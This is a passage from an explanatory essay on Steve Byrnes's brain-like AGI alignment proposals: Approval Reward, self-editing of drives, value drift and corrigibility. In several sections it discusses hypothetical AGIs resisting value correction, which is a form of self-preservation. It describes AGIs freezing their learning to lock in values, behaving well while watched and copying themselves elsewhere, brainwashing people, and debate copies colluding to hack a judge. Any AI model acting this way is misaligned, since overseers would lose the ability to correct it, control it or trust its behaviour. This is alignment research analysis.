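Approval Reward also operates when a friend is absent and a person only imagines their reaction. This is how it can affect second-order preferences. A person's reward function responds to their thoughts, so a wish can matter even if they never act on it. For example, someone who imagines how a friend would react to their secret envy can feel ashamed of it.

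Most rewards in reinforcement learning, such as a point for winning at chess, can't do this because they depend only on a system's behaviour and its effects. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist". He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want him to notice it following rules, but wouldn't become proud of following them.

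Suppose the AGI has Approval Reward and admires its colleague, who dislikes snooping. Before ten more choices about the notebook, it considers deleting its curiosity drive and everything it has learned from that drive. If it keeps the drive, it will ask every time and score a total of 30. If it deletes the drive, it will leave the notebook alone and score 0. So far, it has a reason to keep the drive.

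But it would still feel the pull of the notebook each time it asked. If the thought "I itch to read other people's notebooks" has a value of −5 on each occasion, shame subtracts 50 from the future in which it stays curious. Suppose it is also proud of caring about its colleagues, and that this is worth +2 each time:

| Drive | Advantage of keeping it, from the ten choices | Pride or shame | Total advantage |
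|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | +30 | −50 | −20 |
| Sympathy | +60 | +20 | +80 |

The AGI would delete its curiosity and protect its sympathy. But if it worked instead for an investigative journalist who admired nosiness, it might be proud of its curiosity and could keep it.

An AGI that could edit itself more precisely could do better than deleting curiosity by removing only the urge to read private notebooks. It would still enjoy whatever people agreed to show it, so it would still earn 30 points from asking, without the shame.

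The AGI may also be unable to delete some drives separately. Byrnes thinks that the same innate circuits produce Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward in different everyday situations. If designers copied those circuits into an AGI, deleting one reward might damage the other.

### Whose approval counts

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways someone might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, his friends or favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he becomes one. In the "desire-first" route, he already loves wine. When he hears others talk about it enthusiastically, he comes to admire them, and then takes pride in being like them.

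The second route makes it harder to predict which drives an AGI would disown. A strong curiosity drive could lead the AGI to admire people who find things out, and their imagined approval would then make it proud of being curious. Byrnes thinks something similar explains his own scrupulous honesty. He believes his dislike of confusion and enjoyment of understanding developed into pride in sharing what is true. He says he is still hazy about some details of the mechanism.

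He prefers this route for an AGI because the person-first route could teach it to seem honest instead of being honest. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn, since it affects the other person's reaction more directly. Designers could choose whom the AGI admired, but they would have less control over how it tried to win that person's approval.

An AGI might also escape shame, without deleting any drive, by changing whose approval it imagined. One reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* reported replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character of their own choosing. The reader said they began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and the deaths of loved ones stopped affecting them. They described the outcome as a mess, though not a failed attempt. This is only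 one person's account of their own mind.

Another reader worried that an AGI would edit its internal source of approval or find clever ways to fool people. Byrnes replied that he is very concerned that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't. An AGI would have Approval Reward, like sympathy, only if programmers deliberately included it, and nobody yet knows how.

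### Drives that lose their influence

A shared evaluator guarantees only that sympathy contributes to the score, not that it will ever change a decision. If the notebook were so interesting that reading it earned 12 points from curiosity, reading would score 12 − 8 = 4, and the AGI would read it even though the sympathy drive was working perfectly.

The drive could also stop responding to certain people. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, which help determine whose feelings matter to them. These reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but whether they respond to flies and bees varies from person to person. Motivation also affects whose feelings matter, because someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can either help or avoid the feeling by shutting the person out.

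An AGI could learn to do the same. If it stopped thinking of its colleague as someone with feelings, reading the notebook would score +5. If it instead wrongly believed that the colleague wouldn't mind, the colleague's reaction would correct that belief. But an AGI that ignored the colleague's feelings might get no penalty to learn from, unless the sight of an upset face triggered the drive anyway.

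A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested that concern might instead fade with geographical or ideological distance. Suppose it falls with the square of distance, and a stranger is three times as far from the AGI's circle as its colleague is. The stranger's distress would count for 8/9 of a point, so reading their notebook would score about 4.1 and asking would still score 3. The AGI would treat its colleague well but read the stranger's notebook without asking. If concern fell with the fourth power of distance, the stranger's distress would count for only about 0.1 of a point.

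Freezing the learning process would weaken a drive in another way. Suppose the AGI set its learning rate to zero and later read a new colleague's diary, having no reason to avoid it. When the colleague got upset, the sympathy drive would still respond, and the steering subsystem could make the AGI stop what it was doing. But the AGI would learn nothing from the penalty and might open the diary again the next day.

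### The motive to stop learning

The AGI might freeze its learning to protect its values, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would. But its evaluator starts out more or less random, so an early freeze could lock in values far from what its designers intended.

Byrnes calls the resulting problem a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for thinking a system is safe. Early in training, the AGI has the wrong values but is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. Later, it is competent enough to interfere but, if all goes well, it has become corrigible, which for Byrnes means that it wants people to know what is really happening, stay in control and be able to turn it off. It therefore endorses the process that updates its goals. He leaves out a third possibility, making interference impossible even for a very intelligent and determined AGI, because he considers it unrealistic.

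The second reason has to apply before the first stops applying. If the AGI learned how to interfere in June and became corrigible in August, neither reason would protect its designers in July. A single evaluator doesn't prevent such a gap, because in Byrnes's design the AGI gets better at understanding its own code by making predictions and checking them, while its corrigibility depends on what its rewards have taught it to value. Reading a programming manual could improve its understanding of its code without affecting its corrigibility.

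Designers might not notice the gap. Today they train a system, see what it does, and switch it off or edit it if they dislike the result. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* argues that this will stop working once a system can plan around its programmers' intervention. Byrnes compares such planning to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. An AGI with bad values could behave well while its designers were watching and make copies of itself elsewhere.

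Approval Reward might make the handoff easier. People generally think it is normal for their values to change over the years, and Byrnes attributes this to approval shaping their second-order preferences. Someone whose friends and heroes would admire a person who grows and reconsiders wants to be that kind of person. An AGI with the same attitude might welcome correction.

But he thinks Approval Reward can also create some resistance. A person's desires and their choice of whom to admire influence each other, which can mildly lock in both. Approval Reward also produces a desire to impress real people in the future. An AGI that wanted a colleague to admire it next month would have a reason to preserve that desire until then. In the extreme case, a superintelligence that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it.

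### Two dilemmas about changing values

Even if an AGI were corrigible, its designers would still have to decide how much its values should keep changing. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two dilemmas that Byrnes has struggled with.

The first, which he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", concerns the signals that train the AGI's gut reactions about what is good or bad. If the updates continue, new technology will eventually lead to situations where the signals no longer match what the designers intended. For example, a drug might keep the colleague from ever getting upset, and the AGI would then learn from its sympathy drive that reading the notebook was harmless.

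If the updates stop, the AGI will still learn new facts, and its old reactions may no longer mean what they once did. It might have a firm aversion to reading private notebooks, but people might start recording their private thoughts in a form it doesn't recognise as a notebook. A change in its basic picture of the world could do more damage. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that convinces it that everything has a mind. When it applies its old values to this new picture, it no longer values people's lives above those of rocks.

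The second is the "value drift dilemma". If designers don't lock in certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock them in, they rule out moral progress, and the AGI may break when its circumstances change.

Byrnes finds all four options intuitively unacceptable. He says he would reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, switch to another, and then reject that one because of the other side. At times this felt to him like an argument that no good solution exists. He now regards both dilemmas as facts of life that people would face even if AGI were impossible.

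If he has to choose, he leans towards letting the updates continue rather than locking values in, since human societies already work this way. He also thinks the AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. But the same motive makes the handoff dangerous, because an AGI with bad values would try to preserve those too.

### Whether the plans would last

Byrnes believes that all the plans he proposes would, "if they work at all", be stable under reflection, meaning that an AGI that thought carefully about its own design would choose to keep it. He says this in a footnote to a passage about choosing whom the AGI admires, and adds that he might be missing something and hasn't thought about it very carefully.

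Byrnes suggests leaving out spite by fixing the setting that distinguishes friends from enemies so that it is always positive. One commenter doubted that designers could separate friendly drives from hostile ones. He or she suspected that whatever produces the friendly drives would also produce the hostile ones, and that more capable systems would increasingly resist the separation. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus control the two kinds of drives, which would make them easier to separate, but neither he nor the commenter offers direct evidence.

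Another commenter proposed that the AGI should predict where a whole series of changes would lead before accepting the first. Otherwise, an AGI that changed itself whenever people gave it feedback could drift far from its original values. If it looked ahead, it could refuse a step in a series that would end in torture. This would help with the long series of small edits that got past the check in Opryshko and colleagues' experiment.

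The commenter noted that looking ahead could also protect values the AGI had acquired at random. To address this, the commenter suggested starting with reasonably good values and adding some motivation to defer to human feedback that didn't depend on the consequences. That makes the AGI's drives early in training especially important, because its later judgements about what to keep would depend on them.

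### If each drive could plan for itself

In a mind with separate learners, one drive's learner could favour deleting another drive. Suppose curiosity and sympathy each have a complete learner that can make plans, and they consider deleting sympathy before the usual ten choices:

| Learner | Delete sympathy and read | Keep sympathy and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 50 | 30 |
| Sympathy | −80 | 0 |
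| Total | −30 | 30 |

If Byrnes's design estimated each drive's contribution separately, its scorecard would show the same figures, but no part of the system would act on curiosity's figures alone. Here, by contrast, curiosity has its own learner, which could look for a way to make the edit.

Byrnes considers a similar possibility for learned desires. An AGI that wanted both X and Y could get more X if it stopped wanting Y, so one desire might achieve "total victory" over the other. He tentatively thinks this is unlikely, because an agent with diminishing returns from both X and Y would want to keep dividing its time between them.

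For example, suppose an AGI has ten hours to divide between activities X and Y, and scores its plans by ln x + ln y, where x and y are the hours it spends on each. An equal split scores about 3.2. If it erased its desire for Y, it would spend all ten hours on X. Its present values rate that plan as infinitely bad, because ln y goes to negative infinity as y goes to zero. A learner that cared only about X would prefer the edit, because ln 10 is greater than ln 5.

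An arbitrator could stop curiosity's learner if every edit needed the arbitrator's approval. Adding up the learners' scores would be enough to block the edit while the AGI was calm, but not while it was angry. A veto would protect sympathy better, because sympathy's learner could block the edit whatever its weight. In this respect, separate learners could preserve a drive more reliably than a single evaluator does.

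Rivalry between the learners wouldn't be enough to protect them. Byrnes makes this point about AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two copies of an AGI argue for opposite answers and the winner gets a reward, in the hope that they will keep each other in check. He finds this dubious because one copy might find a way to hack the other during the debate, and it is unclear whether attack or defence would be easier. The two might also hack the judge together so that both got the reward. Or training might have left them both wanting something unrelated to winning, and they could cooperate to get it.

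The same problems could arise among drives if their learners were capable enough. Curiosity's learner might edit sympathy's learner without going through the arbitrator. If both learners sought more reward, they could agree to set both rewards to the maximum, and a veto wouldn't help because neither would object. They might agree not to edit each other, but each would need a way to detect cheating. The modules that controlled Pac-Boy couldn't do any of this because they only scored moves.

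A veto would also protect drives that designers wanted to remove. Byrnes thinks they should eventually turn off an AGI's curiosity drive, because a sufficiently curious system might wipe out humanity to make room for supercomputers that calculate more digits of π. He expects that turning it off would make an intelligent system more capable, but programmers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, with AGIs that could be deceiving them. If curiosity had its own learner with a veto, that learner would have a reason to refuse at every stage. A single evaluator might accept the change if the AGI had come to care more about finishing its work than about making discoveries along the way.
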